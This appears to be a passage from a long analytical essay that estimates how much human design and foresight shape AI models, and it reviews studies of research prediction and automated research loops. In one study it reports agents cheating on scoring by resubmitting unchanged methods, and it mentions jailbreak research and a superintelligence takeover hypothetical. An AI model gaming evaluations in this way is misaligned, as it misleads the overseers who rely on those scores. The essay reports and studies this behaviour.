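The longest of these descriptions would fit into a single text message. ResNet-152's five best guesses missed the correct label on 4.49% of the test pictures. Its short description implies that this error rate is very probably below 9.5% on new pictures of the same kind, even with the least favourable count.

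Arora's talk the same year, *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, described a smaller related network, ResNet-34, in 190 words. By a looser count, the description came to about 2,500 bits, or one bit for every 8,000 of the network's 20 million weights.

The length of these descriptions excludes everything the network learns from ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures, because the referee already has them. It also excludes the particular finished weights. The referee starts training from different random weights and ends up with a very different finished set, and the description only has to produce similar performance for most random starts. About 1,000 bits is therefore enough to specify how to make a network as good as ResNet-152, but far too few to specify the weights of a particular copy.

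The figures also show how little one can learn about a design by counting discards. In the talk, Arora cites an estimate that researchers had tested between 10 million and 100 million models on ImageNet's test pictures. Under the limit on selection, that many discards could have supplied up to 100 million bits. Each of the two published designs contains at most about 1,000 bits that a well-informed expert from 2012 didn't already know, though researchers may have learned much else from the field's failed trials that went into neither design.

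The length of a design's description also doesn't show how its makers arrived at it. According to a slide in the talk, it is "immaterial how the model was created". The 1,000-bit description would be the same length whether the design came from brilliant reasoning, thousands of failed experiments or both.

A modern language model would take longer to describe, because its makers also choose and filter the training text and train it in more stages, but the instructions are probably still far shorter than the file of weights they produce. In that sense, people who count few bits of human design in a model are right, but that doesn't mean the design has little effect.

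### Chosen bits and working bits

Scott Aaronson made a related objection in the discussion of *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the 2007 essay with the 25-megabyte estimate that Yudkowsky later withdrew. Aaronson asked readers to imagine writing a program in which many bits arise at random, many others follow mechanically from earlier bits, and the programmer can set a bit deliberately at most K times. He asked whether the finished program would contain at most K bits of meaningful information.

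In one sense it might, because the programmer chose only K bits. But someone who examined the program could find that far more than K of its bits, perhaps all of them, were useful. The K chosen bits could interact with the random ones in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. Aaronson doubted that even God could always compress the program into about K bits, because it also depends on the random ones. At best, there might be a way to choose K bits, given the random ones, that usually led to a program that did much the same thing.

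Yudkowsky replied that genomes are different, because selection has to protect all the DNA that matters against copying errors, including DNA that arose without selection. He accepted that a small genome can lead to billions of useful neurons, and that evolution can alter many more bases than it gains bits, for example by copying a gene and changing the copy.

Aaronson later said that he had misread the argument. He had thought it was about how much information selection could add over all the generations since life began, but it was about the amount of DNA that selection can protect at one time.

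Aaronson's point applies more directly to neural networks than to genomes. A model's weights don't decay from one copy to the next, so preserving them requires no selection. Training also starts from random weights and proceeds by calculation, much like Aaronson's program. A lab may have chosen only a million bits of a model whose file contains 160 billion, and the other bits may all still be useful.

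Rip van Winkle's description is close to Aaronson's best case, because it leads to a network that performs about equally well from most random starts. Such a description was possible because training is fairly reliable. If different random starts usually led to different sorts of model, the researchers would have to specify the start or accept less control over the result.

Comparing chosen bits with total bits therefore can't show what share of a model its designers are responsible for. The 1,000 imaginary research teams gained one bit for every 16,000 in a model's file, but those bits could affect all the others, so it doesn't follow that the teams built only one part in 16,000 of the model. The ratio does show that they can't have chosen every bit separately.

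### What one observed bit can unlock

The limit described so far applies to what a researcher can do by making decisions. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, asked a related question, which was how many extra bits of optimization someone can achieve by observing one more bit about the world. Wentworth guessed that the answer was at most one.

In some settings that guess is correct. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a device that tries to reduce the uncertainty about a system. They proved that

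reduction with observation ≤ greatest reduction without observation + bits observed

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the device can either flip it or leave it alone. If the device acts without checking the switch, the final position is as uncertain as before. If it checks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up down, which removes one bit of uncertainty.

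*Do-Divergence* proves a similar result by comparing someone who observes before acting with someone who takes the same mix of actions blindly. The difference between their outcomes, in bits, is at most the mutual information between the first person's actions and observations. The essay applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a tiny door to gather all the molecules of a gas on one side of a box. Each molecule has a 1 in 2 chance of being on that side anyway, so gathering n molecules takes n bits of optimization. The demon's actions must therefore reflect at least n bits of information about the molecules.

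Wentworth measured optimization differently, by how much information a person's actions can transmit to the outcome. By this measure, the guess was wrong. In the counterexample, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. With the wrong password, the output is always zero.

Suppose a channel transmits a million bits if the sender enters the correct 50-bit password, and nothing otherwise. A sender who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average the channel carries about a billionth of a bit. A sender who has seen the password can transmit all million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits to what the sender can transmit, far more than one for each bit observed.

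This doesn't contradict the two theorems. Knowing the password is worth exactly 50 bits by the measure in *Do-Divergence*, because a person who sends the same message with a random password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. The million bits measure how many different messages the sender could get through. The sender still has to choose each bit of the message, so the limit on steering also holds.

In AI research, for example, a learning rate that is much too high produces a useless model, whatever text the lab uses. A workable rate may take only a few bits to specify, and it doesn't determine which text to use, but without it every decision about the text is wasted.

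A common reply to the password example is that it works only where someone has already built the channel and connected it to the password. One reader said that if the whole world worked like a lock, we would have magic, with small gestures producing massive results. Another commenter answered that some knowledge does work rather like this. Someone who knows which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, can make fertiliser for huge amounts of food.

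The first reader replied that a chemist also needs to know what is in the tanks, and then worked out the idea for a world made of a long tape of bits, in which simple rules swap bits without destroying information. A single observed bit could still allow any amount of optimization in this world, but only if the observer also knew the rules, and knowing them in full took more bits than the optimization gained. With one kind of rule, moving each bit required knowing four positions on the tape. On a tape of a million bits, each position takes 20 bits to specify, so moving one bit required 80 bits of knowledge.

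Regular rules take much less information to specify. The instruction "swap these two whole sections" is short, however long the sections are. The laws of nature are also regular, which may be why a little physics or chemistry is so useful. Gradient descent gives researchers a similar advantage, because one short rule applies to every weight at every step. The password example is therefore a fairly good model of AI research, as long as one remembers that other people built most of the system that a researcher's choices act on.

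A more extreme case came up in another discussion of the same ideas. Someone sends a few lines of code to a distant computer and starts a superintelligent system that rearranges the world. Three lines of 40 characters might contain 120 bits, so a very short decision has enormous consequences. The reply was that this doesn't let the sender choose the system's goal, which would take more bits.

Suppose the sender has only that one program and can either send it or not. The sender has enormous leverage but only one bit of steering. Sending the program greatly influences what happens, since none of it would happen otherwise, but it would be misleading to say that the sender designed the result.

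### Leverage in evolution

One decision about data or architecture can change billions of weights. Changing a single base of DNA can also alter billions of cells, because a mutation in a fertilised egg passes into nearly every cell of the animal that grows from it. The number of weights changed therefore doesn't distinguish design from natural selection, though people who think design escapes the limits on selection often cite it.

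Some small genetic changes also have large effects on the body. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses cases in which a simple switch, such as the presence of a particular protein, sets off the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say the protein "permits" the process, while the instructions for building the part are already in the cells. The protein therefore has a large effect but very little influence on what forms.

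The filter is partly permissive. Removing the swearing lets a politer model develop, but the examples of how to answer politely come from the remaining text. Calcott argues that separating permissive from instructive causes requires looking at how they interact as well as comparing how specific each one is. The filter's effect, for example, depends on what else is in the text. If most of the pages consist of rude remarks without swear words, the filter won't help much.

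An effect can depend on later circumstances too. Bourrat contrasts a mutation that causes Huntington's disease in everyone who has it with one that causes fever and rigid muscles only under general anaesthesia. Both mutations are present throughout the body, so counting altered cells wouldn't reveal this difference. Similarly, two filters could each change 10 billion weights, with one affecting most of a model's answers and the other affecting only answers to angry users.

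Mutations have this leverage without anyone's foresight, and so do random changes to training code, such as the one that added a new term to a loss function in Co-Reyes and colleagues' search. Changing the random starting weights is an even clearer case. It has as much leverage as the filter, because it changes nearly every finished weight, but it has almost no predictable effect and usually leaves performance about the same.

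Design differs from blind selection in how the designer arrives at a change, not in how many parts the change alters. To show that the filter came from design, the lab would need evidence that it expected politer answers before it trained the models. Great leverage makes such foresight more valuable, because one correct prediction can improve a whole model, but it also makes a mistaken prediction more harmful.

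### Whose influence the training text carries

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and this text contains far more information than the researchers' decisions. At about four characters per token and 1 bit per character, the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix contain roughly 24 trillion bits, without allowing for repetition. The weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up 512 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the model could store at most about a fiftieth of the text's information, which is still far more than any training code contains.

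Whether this information counts as human influence depends on which humans one means. The text clearly counts as influence from people in general, since a language model's vocabulary, its knowledge of history and much of its manner come from what people wrote.

Most of the 24 trillion bits of text shouldn't count toward a measure of how much researchers have shaped a model. The researchers didn't decide what the text says, and most of the people who wrote it weren't trying to influence a model. The *Rip van Winkle's Razor* method avoids counting the text as the lab's work by giving the referee the training data without adding its bits to the total.

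Biologists face a similar question about what an animal learns. In the discussion of *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky separated the brain's learning procedures, which the genome has to specify, from what the brain takes in from its surroundings. A child who grows up in Japan learns Japanese, but no one would count the Japanese dictionary as information in the child's genes. If the research loop corresponds to evolution, the training text corresponds to the child's surroundings.

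The comparison is imperfect because researchers choose a model's training data, whereas evolution didn't select the conversations that a child would overhear. A lab's decisions about which websites to include, how often to repeat each source and which pages to remove therefore count as its own choices, but they contribute no more bits than it takes to write them down. A filter might decide whether to keep each of a billion pages, but if it follows a 46-bit rule, those decisions contain only 46 bits of the lab's choice. The remaining information about which pages survive comes from the pages. If employees instead judged every page individually, they could supply up to a billion bits.

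Labs can also commission text. Suppose a lab pays people to write a million pages of courteous conversation, each 2,000 characters long. At 1 bit per character, that is 2 billion bits, all written to affect the model. It is much more reasonable to call these bits the lab's design than the same number from an old web forum, though the individual writers made most of the choices.

The case is different if another model writes the pages, as with artificial documents about well-behaved AIs. The lab might write a page of instructions, get a million pages back, and perhaps check some of them. The rest of the content comes from the other model, which learned to write from text by people who knew nothing about the project.

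## How well researchers foresee which changes will work

Suppose two teams end up with equally good training recipes, but half of the changes the first team tried were improvements, compared with one in 1,000 for the second. The first team discarded about one change for each one it kept, and the second discarded about 999. A count of discarded changes therefore captures much more of the second team's work than of the first's.

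The hit rate is the share of tried changes that are improvements. At a hit rate of q, selection supplies log₂(1/q) bits per improvement. That is 1 bit for a team whose changes work half the time, and about 10 bits for a team whose changes work about one time in a thousand. If a blind search would need 20 bits to find each improvement, foresight supplied 19 of them in the first team and about 10 in the second.

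Some tests of foresight instead show people two ideas and ask which one did better. If each idea is equally likely to have won, someone who picks the winner with probability a gains on average

1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

A judge choosing between two options gains 1 bit per choice if always right and nothing if guessing at random. At 77% accuracy the gain is about 0.22 bits, and at 60% it is only 0.03.

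These figures are lower than the number of foresight bits, which compares only the chances of success. Someone who is right 77% of the time is 1.54 times as likely to succeed as a coin toss, which is 0.62 foresight bits. The formula 1 − H(a) gives a lower figure because it also accounts for the 23% of choices that are wrong.

### Guessing which of two ideas did better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts and language models to pick the better of two ideas with the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training. Each pair came from a conference paper that compared the two ideas, and the better idea was the one that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The team wrote descriptions of the ideas that left out the results.

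The experts were 25 language-processing researchers. Five of them judged the pairs in each of five topics, 45 pairs in all, and spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin toss would.

Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best score would average about 69%, so the 60% isn't evidence of skill. The experts also didn't agree with each other much. Each matched the majority 75% of the time, while five coin-tossers would each match their group's majority 69% of the time, because their own votes count towards it. Ideas that had complicated mathematics but didn't work often misled the experts.

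The test used only 45 pairs, and the team had picked ones it considered challenging. With that sample size, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts' true accuracy could be as high as 63%. Even 63% accuracy would provide only about 0.05 bits per choice.

The team also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. The model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. It couldn't simply have remembered the results, because at least one idea in each newer pair was published after its knowledge cutoff. It also got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right. The descriptions therefore contained useful information about which idea would win, and the experts mostly failed to use it.

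The model was about as accurate when the older idea had won, so it wasn't relying on guessing that a paper's new method had beaten the older ones. That shortcut could have helped because researchers tend to publish methods that work. The team also tested the model on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) ran a larger test in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and kept 869 for testing. A model with 8 billion weights was right 77.1% of the time after training on the other pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without that training. These pairs may be easier than real research decisions, because the researchers left out ideas with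 nearly equal scores. Many of the results were also public before either model existed.

| Who chose | Pairs | Accuracy | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | 0.00 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, same pairs | 45 | 64.4% | 0.06 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 0.05 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, all newer pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, leaderboard ideas | 869 | 61.1% | 0.04 |
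| Trained 8-billion-weight model, leaderboard ideas | 869 | 77.1% | 0.22 |

### Agreeing with experts is a different test

Many research proposals have never been tested, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions instead of results. A language model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

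Before these discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. The final test therefore uses only 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and most of the other models were near chance.

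The 77% corresponds to 0.22 bits of information about another researcher's opinion, which may reveal little about what would happen if someone carried out the proposals. Wen's experts agreed with their majority 75% of the time, but the majority was right no more often than a coin toss. A model could score badly on TASTE because it has poor judgement or because it disagrees with people who are wrong, and its score wouldn't show which.

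*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. The researchers gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what was published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison mostly measures how well a model anticipates what people will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against the model.

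### Choosing experiments one after another

In a real project, researchers see the result of each experiment before they choose the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of choice with eight research problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The person or model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI wrote the code and reported the results, to minimize the effect of coding skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

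Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments, and compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient, so it typically needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score.

Each extra bit of foresight halves the number of trials needed for a success, so if every trial took the same amount of computing, a factor of 2.3 would equal 1.2 bits per success. The team's 95% range for the factor, 1.15 to 4.37, corresponds to 0.2 to 2.1 bits. Some of this advantage may come from learning more from each result rather than better first guesses.

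The baseline is a good human researcher, so the 1.2 bits are in addition to whatever foresight the experts had. The test doesn't compare that foresight with blind changes, but it shows that the experts had some useful judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn included only problems on which an expert could do far better than a simple starting solution within the 40 hours. They also chose problems with quick, clear feedback, which many research projects lack.

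### Retesting published improvements

Researchers publish a change to a model's design after it helps in their own experiments. Another team's retest shows how well the original researchers predicted that it would help elsewhere.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 changes to the transformer. Many did not improve performance in the team's setup. The largest models they tested were small by today's standards, and researchers have proposed many more changes since.

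Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and larger models. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on the same text with the same settings, then compared their average scores on 12 benchmarks. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified model, which leaves 19 changes.

Six changes raised the average by more than twice the estimated variation between training runs, seven made no clear difference, and six made the model worse. Some of 19 changes are likely to look good by luck, so the team also applied a stricter threshold, which only two improvements passed. Training with one of these, HybridNorm, then failed in all three attempts on a model with 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, makes the model completely ignore earlier tokens that would otherwise get little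 attention. It raised the average from 48.3% to 49.2%.

Two successes out of 19 is a hit rate of 11%, which leaves 3.2 bits to selection. If only Softpick counts, the figure is 4.2 bits. Both figures could understate the inventors' foresight, because the team didn't tune the settings separately for each change and some might have helped with different settings. The team also estimated normal variation from only three runs of the unmodified model, so the true variation could plausibly be half as large or several times as large.

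Small tests were a partial guide to larger ones. Every change whose 3-billion-weight model finished training had an effect in the same direction as in the small tests, but the order of the better changes was quite different. Training error could be badly misleading about benchmark scores. Replacing the usual attention calculation with sigmoid attention raised the error by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points.

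Tuning also matters for optimizers, the rules that set how far each weight moves during training. Most teams use one called AdamW, and inventors of new optimizers often report that theirs trains a model much faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers after carefully tuning each one. The best alternatives were only modestly faster than AdamW, and their speedup shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. Many of the larger claims had come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW.

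In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some optimizers were consistently worse than AdamW, while others beat it only for certain lengths of training. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with Sophia and Lion. Sophia had the lowest error and Lion took the least computing time, but models trained with AdamW did best on the final benchmarks. Lion came from an evolutionary search, so disappointing retests aren't limited to ideas that people thought of.

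The optimizer inventors were often right that their methods could help but wrong about how much. A hit rate doesn't show this kind of mistake, because a 1.1x speedup counts as a success even if the inventor expected 2x.

### Hit rates of automated research loops

Published papers mostly leave out failed attempts, but an automated loop can record them all. Karpathy's autoresearch system is a simple example. According to VentureBeat, its agent gives each experiment a fixed amount of computing, typically five minutes on one processor. The agent keeps a change if the error on a separate set of text falls, and otherwise restores the old code.

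In the two-day run, the agent kept about 20 of 700 changes, a hit rate of 2.9%, so each improvement needed about 5.1 bits of selection. Together, the kept changes cut the time to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2 (2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%, or about 0.6% per change.

Other runs had higher hit rates. VibeCodeHQ, a website about AI coding, reports that the agent kept 15 of 83 changes in one run and 29 of 276 in another. Garry's List gives the same figures for the second run.

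These rates may include lucky results. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha notes that some gains from one session didn't appear in the next, and that the agent tested hundreds of changes on the same data. But luck probably can't explain most of the changes the agent kept. If no change had any effect and the scores varied at random, an agent that kept every change that set a new best score would keep about 4 of 83 changes, or 5 of 276, because each new best is harder to beat than the last.

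*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate loop, in which a language model was given about 150 notes taken from 100 research papers and a growing record of its own experiments. The model's main task was to improve on DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative to the usual attention calculation. DeltaNet needs less computing on long texts. Over 1,773 rounds, the model produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet in a second test on larger models.

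The team chose five of the 105 for a much larger test. All five beat DeltaNet's overall average of 51.04%. The best reached 52.01% and the worst 51.11%, a gain so small that it could easily be luck.

In another task, the system spent 300 rounds looking for better ways to train a model by reinforcement learning. Ten of its algorithms beat the existing method on a model with 4 billion weights, but on a model with 14 billion, only three gave clear improvements in every subject the team tested.

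| Loop | Changes tried | Successes | Hit rate | Selection bits per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch, two-day run | about 700 | about 20 | 2.9% | 5.1 |
| autoresearch, one processor | 83 | 15 | 18% | 2.5 |
| autoresearch, eight processors | 276 | 29 | 11% | 3.3 |
| ASI-Evolve, architectures | 1,350 | 105 | 7.8% | 3.7 |
| ASI-Evolve, training algorithms | 300 rounds | 10 | 3.3% | 4.9 |
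| The same, after the larger test | 300 rounds | 3 | 1% | 6.6 |

A low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean a loop has little foresight. An agent can raise its hit rate by making small, safe changes, whereas a search for a new architecture may succeed less often but gain more from each success. The last two rows also show that the same proposals can have very different hit rates depending on how strict the test is. Comparing two researchers' foresight would require setting them the same problem and requiring improvements of the same size.

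### Testing the value of stored knowledge

Xu and colleagues recorded where the designs in the DeltaNet task came from. About 52% came from the notes on human research, 38% came from the system's earlier experiments, and 10% were new. Among the 105 successful designs, 49% came from the notes, 45% came from earlier experiments, and 7% were new.

Across all 1,773 rounds, these figures give hit rates of about 5.6% for designs from the notes, 6.9% for designs from experience and 3.9% for new designs. Designs from the notes were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as new ones, an advantage of half a bit. This estimate is rough because only about seven new designs succeeded.

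The team also tested the system without the notes on a simpler problem, fitting 26 circles into a square. The notes mainly helped the system improve faster at the start. Later, its own record of experiments became the more important source of information.

Neither comparison shows how well the system would do without human knowledge, because even without the notes, the language model that wrote the proposals had learned from human text, including a great deal of programming and mathematics. The notes added roughly half a bit on top of that knowledge, which may itself be worth far more.

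### Automated researchers compared with 28 people

In another experiment, agents competed with human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, in small models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of its three to five safety benchmarks.

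For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

This doesn't show that the agents had better foresight. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Choosing the best of 150 can supply up to 7.2 bits. The researchers submitted about four ideas per problem, so choosing the best of those can supply only about 2 bits. The agents could also learn from each result before proposing the next method.

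The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. If they worked at a steady pace, they had tested at least 20 methods by then, so their early proposals were often no better than the best of a few untested human ones. A better test of foresight would compare each agent's first proposal with each researcher's.

Some apparent hits in such a loop can also be luck. The team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a better score. The team excluded these attempts.

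### Whose foresight an agent uses

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both groups began with a review of human research, so this result doesn't show that the agents no longer need human foresight. In a separate test on one problem, the agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the review and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

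The agents' methods followed published work closely. For the problem of models telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposals involved training the model on its own corrected answers, which built on an earlier paper. For the problem of models seeking power, 95% used an established family of methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another.

Much of the foresight in these proposals therefore comes from people who published earlier experiments. The model works out which of their findings apply to a new problem and how to combine them. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 outperformed experts who had also spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, so it was probably doing more than looking up human ideas. No person predicted that its particular experiments would work.

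People also decide what the agents try to improve. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), human researchers must still judge which measures are worth maximising and why. A loop's hit rate doesn't measure that judgement. An agent could improve its score with nearly every change and still have little effect on the behaviour people care about.

### Near-chance choices and large foresight

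Wen's experts did no better than chance at choosing between two ideas. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers have little foresight, because both ideas in each pair had already passed through a great deal of human judgement. Someone had understood the problem, thought of a method that might help, written a program that ran, and considered the method worth comparing in a paper.

In the earlier 40-bit example, a researcher whose proposals worked one time in eight had 37 bits of foresight. Suppose the researcher now has two such proposals, which succeed or fail independently. Choosing between them by coin toss still gives a one in eight chance of success, so all 37 bits remain. At least one of the two would work 23% of the time, so a perfect judge would raise the chance of success to 23%, adding only 0.9 bits.

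A researcher who has already rejected the ideas that seemed unlikely to work may know little that would help them choose among the rest. Tests that compare two expert ideas measure only how well researchers make this remaining choice. Experts would probably score nearly perfectly if they had to choose between a published idea and a random edit to the training code.

The retests support this interpretation. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes, and only two were clear improvements, but all 19 produced models that trained successfully at the smaller size. By contrast, almost none of the random programs in AutoML-Zero matched the standard method, even on a simple problem.

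None of these studies measured how often blind changes would succeed at the same task, so they can't show how many bits of foresight researchers have. That number also depends on what counts as a blind change. For Karpathy's agent, it could mean typing random characters into the training code, which would almost always break it. It could also mean doubling or halving a setting from a list written by a person. Changes of this second kind might work nearly as often as the agent's own, in which case most of the foresight would have come from the person who wrote the list.

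Publication bias makes the available hit rates even harder to interpret. Researchers are more likely to publish ideas that worked, so the published record exaggerates how often their ideas work. It also makes Wen's test harder, because the weakest ideas never reach a paper and experts don't get the chance to reject them. Automated loops avoid part of this problem by recording their failures, but people are still more likely to publicise a successful run than one that found nothing.
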